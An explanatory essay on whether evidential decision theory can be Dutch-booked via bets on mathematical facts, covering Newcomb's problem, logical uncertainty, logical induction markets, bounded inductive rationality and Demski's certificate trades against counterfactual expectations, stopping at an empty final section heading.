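# Can evidential decision theory be Dutch-booked on mathematical facts?

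## Evidential decision theory, Dutch books and uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks its available acts by how good the news would be that it had taken each one, and takes the highest-ranked act. Under the main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent ranks acts by what they would bring about. Philosophers have argued over the two rules for more than fifty years, mostly through examples in which one of them seems to cost the agent money.

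Another way to test an agent's reasoning is to check whether it can be Dutch-booked. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent will accept but that together lose it money whatever happens, so accepting one seems to show a flaw in the agent's reasoning. The question is whether a bookie can Dutch-book an agent that follows EDT by offering it bets on mathematical facts that are tied to its own choices or to the choices of other agents that reason as it does.

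### Two rules for choosing

Under both rules the agent maximises expected utility: it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adds up the results. The rules differ over which probability to use. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

E(U | a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value the agent places on an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. CDT uses a different quantity:

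E(U | do(a)) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents setting the act directly in one's model of the world. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes this operation as changing the act and whatever lies causally downstream of it, while leaving everything else unchanged. A correlation between the act and some earlier event therefore counts in E(U | a) but not in E(U | do(a)). The same notation can be used with any theory, causal or not, of what would happen if the agent took an act, and the general name for the result is a counterfactual expectation.

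The standard example in which the rules part is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. In a version with small stakes, an agent faces a clear box holding $1 and an opaque box holding either $10 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed which it will do, and put $10 in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would leave the clear box behind. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice it makes, and values only money. By EDT:

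E(U | opaque box only) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

E(U | both boxes) = 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2

So the EDT agent takes one box. For the CDT calculation, let p be the probability that the $10 is in the opaque box. The agent's act cannot change what the predictor did earlier, so p is the same for both acts. Taking the opaque box alone is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 1, so the CDT agent takes both.

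Each side has an argument that its supporters find obvious. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein state the causal argument that it is too late to change the contents of the opaque box, and that taking both boxes causes a better result either way. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds that a friend who could see inside the box and wanted to help would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who took one box nearly always went home with the larger prize. Causal theorists answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

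EDT looks worse in medical versions of the problem. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. With the numbers in the same chapter, smoking has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, so the EDT agent gives up something it enjoys to avoid evidence that it has the gene.

Computing P(o | a) in the EDT formula means dividing by the probability of a, so an act that the agent is certain not to take has no defined evidential value. Yudkowsky and Soares let the agent ignore such acts. They also note a drawback that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977, which is that an EDT agent with extreme enough starting beliefs can end up doing anything. For example, if it begins certain that it will take both boxes, then taking both is the only act with a defined value, so it takes both.

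### Dutch books

Dutch book arguments treat credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, as prices. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should regard 60 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) imagines a man called Alan who has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. A bookie sells Alan such a ticket on each claim.

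| | Ticket on "all", price £0.60 | Ticket on "not all", price £0.50 | Alan's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All whales are mammals | +£0.40 | −£0.50 | −£0.10 |
| Not all whales are mammals | −£0.60 | +£0.50 | −£0.10 |

Alan has paid £1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay £1. To arrange this, the bookie needs to know Alan's credences but nothing about zoology. This is a Dutch book in the strict sense: each bet is acceptable to the agent when offered, and together they lose money however things turn out. A weak Dutch book is a set of accepted bets that loses money in at least one possible case and gains money in none. Losing a bet does not by itself mean that an agent has been Dutch-booked in either sense. Someone who pays 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, and then sees it land tails, was unlucky but made no mistake.

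Dutch book arguments rest on two theorems. If an agent's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. These results matter even if the agent never meets a bookie, or meets one and declines to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to Frank Ramsey the view that the sure loss is a symptom of a conflict among the agent's own evaluations, which approve every bet in a set that can only lose.

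Alan's bets are all on the table at once. Other books spread the bets over time, with the bookie following a plan settled at the start, and philosophers often call these Dutch strategies. The best known is aimed at an agent that plans to change its mind in the wrong way. Say the agent gives a medical test a 0.5 chance of coming back positive, and has a credence of 0.8 that the patient is ill if it does. The rule of updating, or conditionalization, is that on seeing a positive result the agent should move to 0.8. This agent plans to move to 0.6 instead. Before the result arrives, the bookie sells it three tickets, each at a price the agent thinks fair:

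- $1 if the test is positive and the patient is ill, for $0.40
- $0.80 if the test is negative, for $0.40
- $0.20 if the test is positive, for $0.10

The agent has now spent $0.90. After a negative result it collects $0.80. After a positive result it collects $0.20 and sells the first ticket back for $0.60, a fair price given its new credence, so it again receives $0.80. It loses $0.10 either way. The bookie has to know the agent's plan, and the test result once it is in, but doesn't have to predict the result. An agent that conditionalizes on the test result can't be exploited this way when the possible results are mutually exclusive and cover every case, as they do here.

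Sequences of bets matter for decision theory because the agent may have to act as well as revise its beliefs between bets. Its decision rule then affects how much it will pay for a ticket and whether it will sell the ticket back.

### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

In June 2026, Guinness World Records reported in *Pi-high computing achievement* that pi had been computed to a record 314 trillion digits. The quadrillionth decimal digit is about three times as far out. It has a definite value, but nobody has computed it. Someone who had to bet on it would sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1, though no theorem supports this. Mathematicians suspect that all digits appear equally often in pi in the long run but have not proved it, as Eurasia Review's *Pi* explains.

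The value of that digit is a logical fact, so a mathematical statement about it is true or false whether or not the agent has worked it out. Logical uncertainty means giving such statements probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 because reasoning takes time. In one common form, the axioms of probability require a probability of 1 for every logical or necessary truth, so an agent that gives 0.1 to each possible digit breaks them whatever the digit is. Yet picking a digit blindly and being certain of it would hardly be an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that when a person knows a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which, a credence of one half seems more reasonable than certainty.

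An agent can be uncertain in this way about its own decisions. If a computer program makes those decisions, it always returns the same output for the same input, so the statement that it returns "one box" in a given situation is a mathematical statement, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends this to programs that decide by tossing a coin, since the choice to toss the coin is itself a fixed output. Until the program finishes deliberating, it can be as uncertain about its own output as about the quadrillionth digit of pi. It cannot in general find the answer early by simulating itself, because the simulated program would reach the same step and start its own simulation.

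Other facts can depend on the same calculation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world don't influence each other, but if both are doing the same calculation, anyone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure what the other shows. Following a proposal of Yudkowsky's, *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) represents this with a "logical node", an extra variable in a network of probabilities that stands for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Placing the node above both calculators in the network accounts for the match between them. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running a copy of the agent's program, the $10 is in the opaque box exactly when that program returns "one box". The agent's choice and the contents of the box then depend on one logical fact, so a side bet on the contents would be a bet on mathematics tied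 to the agent's own act. An EDT agent needs no special variable to represent this connection, because its conditional probabilities already include it.

### Logical counterfactuals

Any rule that ranks acts by what would happen if the agent took them faces a difficulty here. If the agent is a program that in fact returns "one box", asking what would happen if it took both boxes means asking what would be true if a calculation had a different result. The answer is a logical counterfactual, which is a claim about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different.

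Ordinary counterfactuals are about ways the world could have gone. For example, someone who left an umbrella at home could have brought it. But 6288 + 1048 could not have been 3159, and in standard logic a false arithmetical statement implies every other statement, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. Still, some counterfactuals about mathematics seem meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, elliptic curves (the objects through which Andrew Wiles proved it) should have different properties, but few people would say that the price of bread should be different too. It is difficult to give a general rule for which other facts should change and which should stay the same.

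Suppose the calculator in Paris displays 3159. If we imagine that it is broken, the one in Tokyo still shows 7336. If we imagine that the sum itself comes to 3159, both screens change. A CDT agent with a copy in another room reasons in the first way and holds the copy's act fixed while its own varies. If it reasoned in the second way, the copy's act would vary with its own, but it would then have to decide how to treat a program written differently that always gives the same answers, or a predictor with only a rough sketch of the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the question of which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate by returning a different output, and how that would affect other algorithms, but leaves open whether the question is even meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and gives the probabilities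 that would hold if it were true. They do not know how to define one, and instead give their agent a ready-made diagram of what depends on what. In functional decision theory, their own proposal, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would be best. The theory therefore still lacks a full account of these dependencies, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* also notes.

EDT is attractive here because an agent that is unsure of its output can condition on each possible output without a theory of what arithmetic would be like if it were different. This stops working once the agent has proved what it will do, because the other acts then have probability zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the problem with an agent that knows everything relevant about its situation, including itself, and must choose between $5 and $10. If the agent can already tell that it will not take the $5,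 it is strange for it to ask what would happen if it did.

Even while the agent is unsure, a conditional probability may be an unreliable guide to what would happen. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If a sensible agent picks up the $1, it probably had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. It does not follow that the agent would do well by picking up the $1.

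### Three claims about losing

The claim that EDT can be Dutch-booked on mathematical facts could mean that an EDT agent loses to a bookie who knows more mathematics than it does. Suppose a bookie has secretly computed the quadrillionth digit of pi and found a 4. The bookie sells the agent a ten-cent ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. The ticket cannot pay, so in one sense the loss is certain. But the price was fair by the agent's credences, and a CDT agent with the same credences would have paid it too. Whether bookies with this advantage should count is disputed.

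It could also mean that an EDT agent loses on average to a fair bookie, one who uses no information or mathematical knowledge that the agent lacks. The average is weighted by the agent's own prior probabilities, and in some cases the agent comes out ahead. An agent that maximises expected utility can accept an expected loss in this sense because EDT chooses using probabilities conditional on the act under consideration and on whatever the agent has observed or proved by then. A policy that looks good by those probabilities at each choice can look bad by the probabilities the agent started with.

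Or it could mean that an EDT agent is certain to lose money to a fair bookie, which would be a Dutch book in the full sense. Showing that the agent loses on average does not by itself establish this. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) separates the two results in its case against CDT. It describes a scenario in which the agent makes a single choice and loses money in expectation, then extends the scenario to get a Dutch book over time.

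When the bets are on mathematical facts, losing "for certain" means losing in every possibility the agent cannot yet rule out, including contradictory ones. A Dutch book on the quadrillionth digit of pi must lose the agent money for all ten possible values, although only one is correct. If the bets concern the agent's own output, the bookie may rely on what the agent will do with the tickets it holds, as long as EDT, applied to the agent's beliefs at the time, leads it to take each step.

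## Which bookies count when the bets are on mathematics

A bookie who has secretly computed the quadrillionth digit of pi can take money for certain from an agent that has not, whether the agent follows EDT or CDT. If the agent thinks "odd" and "even" equally likely, the bookie sells it a $0.50 ticket on the losing side, such as "odd" if the digit is 4. The agent loses because it doesn't know the digit, so the loss is not evidence for or against its decision theory.

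A bookie who has peeked at a tossed coin can also guarantee a profit from anyone who thinks heads and tails equally likely, so the bet doesn't have to be about mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on one reading of "sure loss", agents are exposed to a sure loss whenever they are less than certain of a known truth, even if their credences obey the axioms of probability.

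The agent has some protection if it suspects what the bookie is doing. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the bookie knows the digit and sells the losing side, and that otherwise the bookie picks a side at random. The bookie is then three times as likely to offer the "odd" ticket if the digit is even as if it is odd. When the agent hears that offer, it lowers its credence in "odd" to 0.25 and won't pay more than $0.25. This also holds under both rules.

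A bookie's advantage is harder to spot when the bookie doesn't know which ticket will win. Let N be a huge number that takes a long calculation to write out. The agent has credence 0.5 that N is a perfect square. It also thinks N is equally likely to leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 3 when divided by 4, and treats the two questions as unrelated. But even squares are multiples of 4, and odd squares are one more than a multiple of 4, so a square never leaves a remainder of 2 or 3. A bookie who knows this buys two tickets from the agent at the agent's prices. One pays $1 if N is not a square and costs $0.50. The other pays $1 if N is a square with remainder 0 or 1 and costs $0.25.

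| | Agent receives | Agent pays out | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N is not a square | $0.75 | $1 | −$0.25 |
| N is a square with remainder 0 or 1 | $0.75 | $1 | −$0.25 |
| N is a square with remainder 2 or 3 | $0.75 | $0 | +$0.75 |

This book resembles the one against Alan in that the bookie profits without knowing whether N is a square, but here the bookie has to know a theorem that the agent doesn't. Alan's bookie needed no knowledge that Alan lacked. The case in the last row is impossible, but the agent doesn't know that and gives it a credence of 0.25. By the agent's credences, the two sales together have an expected value of zero.

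### Allowing for unfinished reasoning

Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if it is certain of every logical truth and its credences respect every logical relation between claims. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), Eells called this a very unrealistic assumption about any rational scientist. He was discussing a puzzle from the philosopher Clark Glymour. Astronomers already knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein proposed his theory of gravitation, yet the anomaly counted in the theory's favour. If they were already certain of the anomaly, conditioning on it could not have raised their credence in the theory. One answer, which Eells thought sound in outline, is that they learned that the theory accounts for the anomaly. This is a logical fact, so a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known it.

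*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits Eells with the point that only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from Dutch books as usually defined, because a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing this by judging reasoners by the possibilities still open to them, meaning those they have not ruled out by observation, calculation or any other kind of thinking. A set of bets then shows that an agent is irrational only if the agent loses money in every one of those possibilities. The tickets on N don't show this, because the agent has not ruled out the last row. Once it learns the theorem about squares, that row disappears, and the agent's prices for the other two cases have to add up to $1. If it goes on selling the pair for $0.75, the bookie has a genuine Dutch book.

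Hacking's proposal protects agents that never bother to think as well as those that have not had time. An agent that had failed to notice that a claim and its negation can't both be true could even use it to defend Alan's prices. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead kept the ordinary standard, by which intermediate credences in settled mathematical claims are incoherent, but treated incoherence as a matter of degree that a reasoner can reduce by learning. For example, someone unsure of the value of π could scatter random points over a square and measure the fraction that fall inside the largest circle that fits in it, which should be close to π/4. Ordinary Bayesian updating handles this kind of learning well. It is less clear how it would handle a mathematician who becomes more confident in one conjecture after seeing a proof of a related one.

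### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's changing credences as prices in a market that opens every day. On day n, a share in the sentence φ costs P_n(φ), and it is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner must buy and sell at these prices. Meanwhile, a separate process proves theorems. In the standard example, the theorems available on day n are those with proofs of at most n characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

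A trader in this market is a program that uses the prices so far to produce buy and sell orders each day. It is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value the trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems proved so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Many of these labellings are mathematically impossible, like the last row of the table above, but nobody has refuted them yet. Each labelling gives a plausible value for the trader's cash and shares.

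A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days and all these labellings, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the criterion as one answer to logical uncertainty and applies it to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" in a game. If the opponent is a known program, whether it cooperates is a mathematical fact too.

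The bookie who knows that the quadrillionth digit is a 4 is certain to win a bet that it is even, but this does not exploit the market, because the winnings are bounded. Suppose the bookie buys one share in "the digit is even" for $0.50. Until a proof arrives, the share is worth $1 under some labellings and nothing under others, so the bookie's plausible net worth is either +$0.50 or −$0.50. After the proof, it can only be +$0.50. Buying a million shares would raise the limit on winnings to $500,000 but would not remove it.

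Forbidding every certain gain would be hopeless, because it would again require logical omniscience. For any provable sentence, however hard the proof, there is a short program that buys one share in it on the first day and then stops trading. The program needs no mathematical skill, because the sentence is written into it. To keep all such programs from profiting, the market would have to price every provable sentence at $1 from the start.

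By contrast, a market could price "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day forever. Suppose a trader buys one share a day and a proof arrives on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it ever stands to lose. From day 10 onwards each share is worth $1, so after n days the trader is ahead by $0.50 × n, which is $500 after 1,000 days and keeps growing. The reasoner could have stopped the losses by correcting the price once the proof arrived, so an endless series of losses shows a failure to learn, which a single loss does not.

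The time limit on traders excludes bookies who win by betting on endless series that the reasoner could not have learned to predict. Suppose that on day n the market prices the claim "the 2^n-th binary digit of pi is 1" at $0.50. By day 50 this is beyond the quadrillionth binary digit. A bookie with unlimited computing power could win every day and gain without limit. But if no polynomial-time program can predict these digits better than chance, the criterion does not cover such a bookie. A simple trader that bought "1" every day might have long lucky runs, but its losses would have no fixed limit either, so it would not exploit the market.

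Some bad prices give a trader an endless profit without any theorems. If the market always priced a sentence at $0.60 and its negation at $0.50, a trader could sell one share of each every day and keep $0.10. A trader can exploit other bad prices by spotting a pattern before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The price of "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" must approach $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input takes far longer. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares too cheaply and wait for the results.

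Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computable market can meet the criterion, even with sentences about its own prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its price is below $0.50. If the price is below $0.50, buyers profit, and if it is $0.50 or more, sellers do. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50 would leave no stable price. They therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

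The criterion does not limit how bad prices can be on a given day. Even Alan's prices would satisfy it if the market corrected them the next morning. So it can't settle whether losing a particular set of three or four bets reveals a mistake. We still need something like Hacking's list of open possibilities for that.

### From credences to choices

Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm is not a method for making decisions. In Newcomb's problem, a market could have sensible prices for "the agent takes one box" and "the opaque box is full", and the agent would still have to decide whether to maximise E(U | a) or E(U | do(a)). An agent that chooses by the market's conditional expectations needs a separate analysis, because it must also price what follows from acts it may never take.

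*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a standard directly to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In each decision, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has hypotheses, which are procedures that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. On average and in the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

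Suppose the choice in round t is between a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a certain reward of 0.6. The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and expect 0.6" is right every time, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at or above 0.6. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If the digits are unpredictable, taking them earns only about 0.5 on average, so the agent has to choose the 0.6 in almost every round. If the certain reward is 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends the digits and estimates slightly less than 0.5 will earn more than its estimate on average, so the agent must learn to choose the digits.

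Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a reward tied to the agent's own choice. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem, and 0 if it chooses B. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other is worth more, so no such agent can know every logical fact and always take the better option. Their bounded agent judges options only by the rewards it receives. Since B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent comes to choose A almost always. EDT also recommends A, because the expected reward conditional on taking B is 0.

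Their main result on losing money is that if every decision includes an option that the agent can easily identify and that pays at least some known amount, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those amounts. Declining a bet guarantees that the agent keeps its money, so no bookie can make it lose a fixed average sum per decision forever. By a similar result, if an option's rewards look random to any reasoner with limited computing time but have a known average, the agent will do at least that well on average.

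These guarantees still allow an agent's total losses to grow without limit. An agent that lost $1 on decisions number 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have lost $1,000 after a million decisions, but the theorem does not rule this out because the average loss per decision would shrink towards zero. The theory also has the agent consider only the reward for its present decision, ignoring how the choice affects later ones. This makes the theory awkward to apply to a book in which the agent buys a ticket today and sells it back tomorrow.

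The guarantees also do not carry over to EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in simple problems, and learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem because that option reliably pays more when they take it. But the agents are not defined by maximising expected utility, and Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in such problems. An EDT agent with badly chosen conditional probabilities might lose money that a bounded inductive agent would keep.

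### What a construction has to show

A set of bets on mathematical facts counts as a Dutch book against EDT only if the bookie has no theorem or other information that the agent lacks. The bookie may still learn new facts between bets if the agent learns them too. One way to check is whether the agent could carry out the bookie's plan itself. The agent couldn't carry out "sell whichever side of the digit bet will lose", because it doesn't know which side that is. It could carry out "buy the ticket back if the medical test is positive", because both parties see the result.

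The agent must also find each bet acceptable when the bookie offers it. For an EDT agent, E(U | accept) must exceed E(U | decline), given everything the agent believes at that point, including which tickets it holds and what it expects to do later. If the two are equal, the agent may decline, so the bookie must be able to offer a slightly better price and still profit. Accepting a bet can be evidence about whether it will pay, so a ticket that looks cheap given the agent's overall credence in the fact may not be worth buying.

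Finally, the agent must lose money in every case it had not ruled out when the betting began. If it gains in even one of them, including an impossible one such as a square that leaves a remainder of 3, the bookie has shown at most an expected loss. Cases that the agent rules out during the betting still count, because they were open when it accepted the earlier bets.

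## The Dutch book against counterfactuals that differ from conditional expectations

In 2020 Abram Demski, who also worked with Oesterheld and Conitzer on bounded inductive rationality, described a pair of trades that comes close to meeting these conditions. But the agent that loses money is not the one that follows EDT. It is an agent that ranks acts by what would happen if it took them, and the bookie exploits any gap between that expectation and the conditional one. Demski's notation is:

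edt(a) = E(U | a)

cdt(a) = E(U | do(a))

Here "cdt" covers every counterfactual expectation, including one that comes from a theory of logical counterfactuals.

### A certificate on one act

The bookie picks an act a for which the two numbers differ and to which the agent gives a positive probability. Just before the agent decides, the bookie sells it a certificate. If the agent takes a, the certificate pays

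s · (cdt(a) − U)

where U is what the agent gets from the original decision and s is +1 if cdt(a) is the larger number and −1 if edt(a) is. If this comes out negative, the holder pays the bookie. If the agent takes any other act, nobody pays anything.

Before it starts choosing, the agent treats its coming act as an uncertain event and uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it values the certificate at P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|. The bookie charges 2d, with d small enough that the charge is less than that value.

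While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for d. The agent can now combine each original act with either keeping the certificate or selling it. For any act other than a, the certificate pays nothing, so selling is better by d. For a, the agent values the certificate at its counterfactual expectation, s · (cdt(a) − cdt(a)), which is zero, so selling is again better by d. The agent therefore sells whichever act it takes, and has lost d.

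In the $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong, an agent that gives probability 1/2 to taking only the opaque box (one-boxing) also gives probability 1/2 to the box being full. For one-boxing, edt is 10 and cdt is 5, so s = −1 and the certificate pays U − 5 if the agent one-boxes. In advance, the agent sees a 1/2 chance that it will one-box, find $10 and collect $5 on the certificate, so it values the certificate at $2.50. With d = 1, the agent pays $2 for it.

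When the CDT agent chooses, it holds the contents of the box fixed, so it thinks that if it one-boxed, the certificate would be as likely to cost it $5 as to pay it $5.

| Act | Causal value, keeping the certificate | Causal value, selling it for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Both boxes | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

The agent takes both boxes and sells. It loses $1 to the bookie, as it would have if it had one-boxed and sold. The loss is certain even if the predictor makes mistakes, because the sale cancels the certificate. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the certificate is worth $2 in advance instead of $2.50, so the bookie has to charge a little less.

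The bookie needs to know only edt(a), cdt(a) and P(a), all of which the agent also knows, and doesn't have to guess what the agent will do. Nobody observes anything between the two trades. Some readers replied that the agent does learn something, because when it considers an act it supposes that it will take that act. Demski answered that considering an act is different from learning that one will take it. And if an agent can tell that it will want to sell at half price whatever it learns, it should not have bought.

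An EDT agent with the same beliefs would also pay $2 for this certificate, but it would not sell it for $1. One-boxing and keeping the certificate has an evidential value of 10 + 5 = 15, one-boxing and selling has 11, and taking both boxes has at most 2. So the agent one-boxes, keeps the certificate and collects $5 on it, for a net gain of $3 from the bookie.

The bookie could try selling a certificate on the other act, taking both boxes. For that act, cdt is 6 and edt is 1, so the certificate pays 6 − U, and an agent unsure of its act again values it at $2.50. An EDT agent that buys it for $2 and then decides to one-box will sell it for $1, since it would now pay nothing. The agent loses $1, but the bookie could not count on this without knowing more than the agent about what it would do. If the agent had taken both boxes, which it had not ruled out when it bought the certificate, it would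 have kept the certificate, collected $5 and finished $3 ahead.

### When the prediction is a calculation

None of these figures depends on how the predictor works. If it runs a copy of the agent's program, "the box is full" is a mathematical claim, and the agent still gives it a probability of 1/2 while deliberating. A theory of counterfactuals that varies the agent's own act while holding the copy's output fixed gives one-boxing a value of 5, as before. The bookie sells the same certificate for $2 and buys it back for $1. The certificate is now a bet on the result of a calculation that neither the agent nor the bookie has done.

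If the theory instead lets the copy's output change along with the agent's act, one-boxing has a counterfactual value of 10, the same as its evidential value, so the bookie has no profitable trade to offer. The trades therefore bear on the unsolved problem of which facts should change when we imagine an algorithm returning a different output. Demski concluded that, for any act with positive probability, a theory of logical counterfactuals must give the same expectation as conditioning on the act. Demski did not take this demanding requirement as a reason to abandon counterfactuals for EDT, partly because of Troll Bridge, a problem in which an agent's proofs about an act distort its conditional expectations.

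The requirement also limits theories that favour one-boxing. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a questionnaire that the agent filled in last week and remembers perfectly. Since the agent already knows its answers, its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so under EDT it should take both boxes. Demski pointed out that timeless decision theory, a forerunner of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, must also prescribe two-boxing whenever the predictor knows no more than the agent about what the agent will choose. Otherwise its counterfactual expectations differ from the conditional ones, and a bookie can exploit the difference.

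### If the agent sees the second offer coming

The agent in the example paid $2 as though it would keep the certificate. If the agent knows that the bookie will later offer $1 for the certificate, and that it will accept, then it knows that buying will lose it $1, so it should refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer noticed the same weakness in a simple scheme where a seller lets a buyer undo a purchase for a fee. They insist that the agent should know all the rules in advance, so the bookie can't avoid this problem by keeping the second offer secret.

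An earlier version of the argument, in Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), avoids this. It uses a problem called Death in Damascus, in which an agent can stay in the city or run, and Death waits wherever he has predicted the agent will be. The CDT agent thinks each act equally likely and expects, causally, to survive with probability 1/2 whichever it chooses. As part of its choice, it may make a side bet that costs 1 util (a unit of utility) and pays 3 if it lives. By causal expectations this is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts. After it has acted, but before it sees anything, the bookie offers it 0.5 utils in return for 3 if it lives. The agent is now sure that it will meet Death, so it expects never to pay the 3 and accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel, leaving it 0.5 utils down whether or not it lives.

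The bookie makes the second offer whether or not the agent took the first. The agent may foresee that it will accept the second offer, but refusing the first would not prevent this, and the first still looks worth 0.5 utils on its own.

The same change works for the Newcomb trades. Instead of buying back the certificate, the bookie pays the agent $1 to issue an identical one, whether or not the agent already holds the original. The agent can foresee that it will accept this offer while choosing, and that accepting will leave it $1.50 worse off on average, but it can't stop itself. Buying the first certificate for $2 still looks like a gain of $0.50, so the agent buys it and ends up with a certain loss of $1.

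### Whether the agent can be unsure of its act

The probability of 1/2 is hard to defend in the Newcomb example. Taking both boxes always has the higher causal value, so an agent that knows it follows CDT can give one-boxing a probability of zero before the bookie arrives. It will then pay nothing for a certificate on one-boxing. The only act left is taking both boxes, which has an expected value of $1 under both CDT and EDT.

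Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to acts the agent is sure it won't take, but thinks real agents are rarely that sure, because they are still working out which act is best. One way to guarantee some doubt is to build the agent so that it refuses any act it can prove it will take. If its logic is sound, it can then never prove what it will do.

Demski also argues that CDT is meant to advise all agents, including those that don't reliably follow it and so can't use it to predict their own actions. Defenders of CDT rely on this assumption when they use the smoking case against EDT, because if an agent strictly followed either theory, a gene would not be what made it smoke. Death in Damascus is a stronger example than Newcomb's problem, since even an agent that follows CDT perfectly has trouble predicting its own choice. Once it becomes confident that it will run, staying looks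 better, and vice versa.

The uncertainty also has to last until the agent chooses. A commenter on Demski's 2020 argument pointed out that an agent's expectations may shift between the two trades. If more thought raises the Newcomb agent's credence that the box is full from 0.5 to 0.8, one-boxing and keeping the certificate has a causal value of 8 + 3 = 11, while taking both boxes and selling has 9 + 1 = 10. The CDT agent keeps the certificate, one-boxes, and takes $3 from the bookie if the predictor is right. Writing the certificate in terms of the agent's later beliefs doesn't help if the agent expects to know its act by then, because its counterfactual and conditional expectations will agree about the act it takes. The bookie therefore has to make both trades just before the choice. This timing matters for mathematical facts because an agent's credence in them can change just through further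 thought.

For an act a with probability zero, Demski tried reversing the trades, so that the bookie pays the agent to accept the certificate and later charges the agent to get rid of it. This fails because the agent takes some other act, which voids the certificate, and so has no reason to pay. The argument then shows at most that CDT ranks taking a and being exploited above taking a and not being exploited, though it recommends neither.

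The most the bookie can charge is proportional to P(a). Since the logical induction criterion allows small losses, an agent could satisfy the criterion even if its two expectations differ for acts it hardly ever takes. Demski conjectures that the expectations must converge over a long series of decisions if the probability of the acts stays above some fixed level. The agent also has a reason to try such acts. If it looks far enough ahead and knows that no single mistake can ruin it, a large gap between cdt(a) and edt(a) is worth investigating, which it can do by taking a.

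### Slips and cosmic rays

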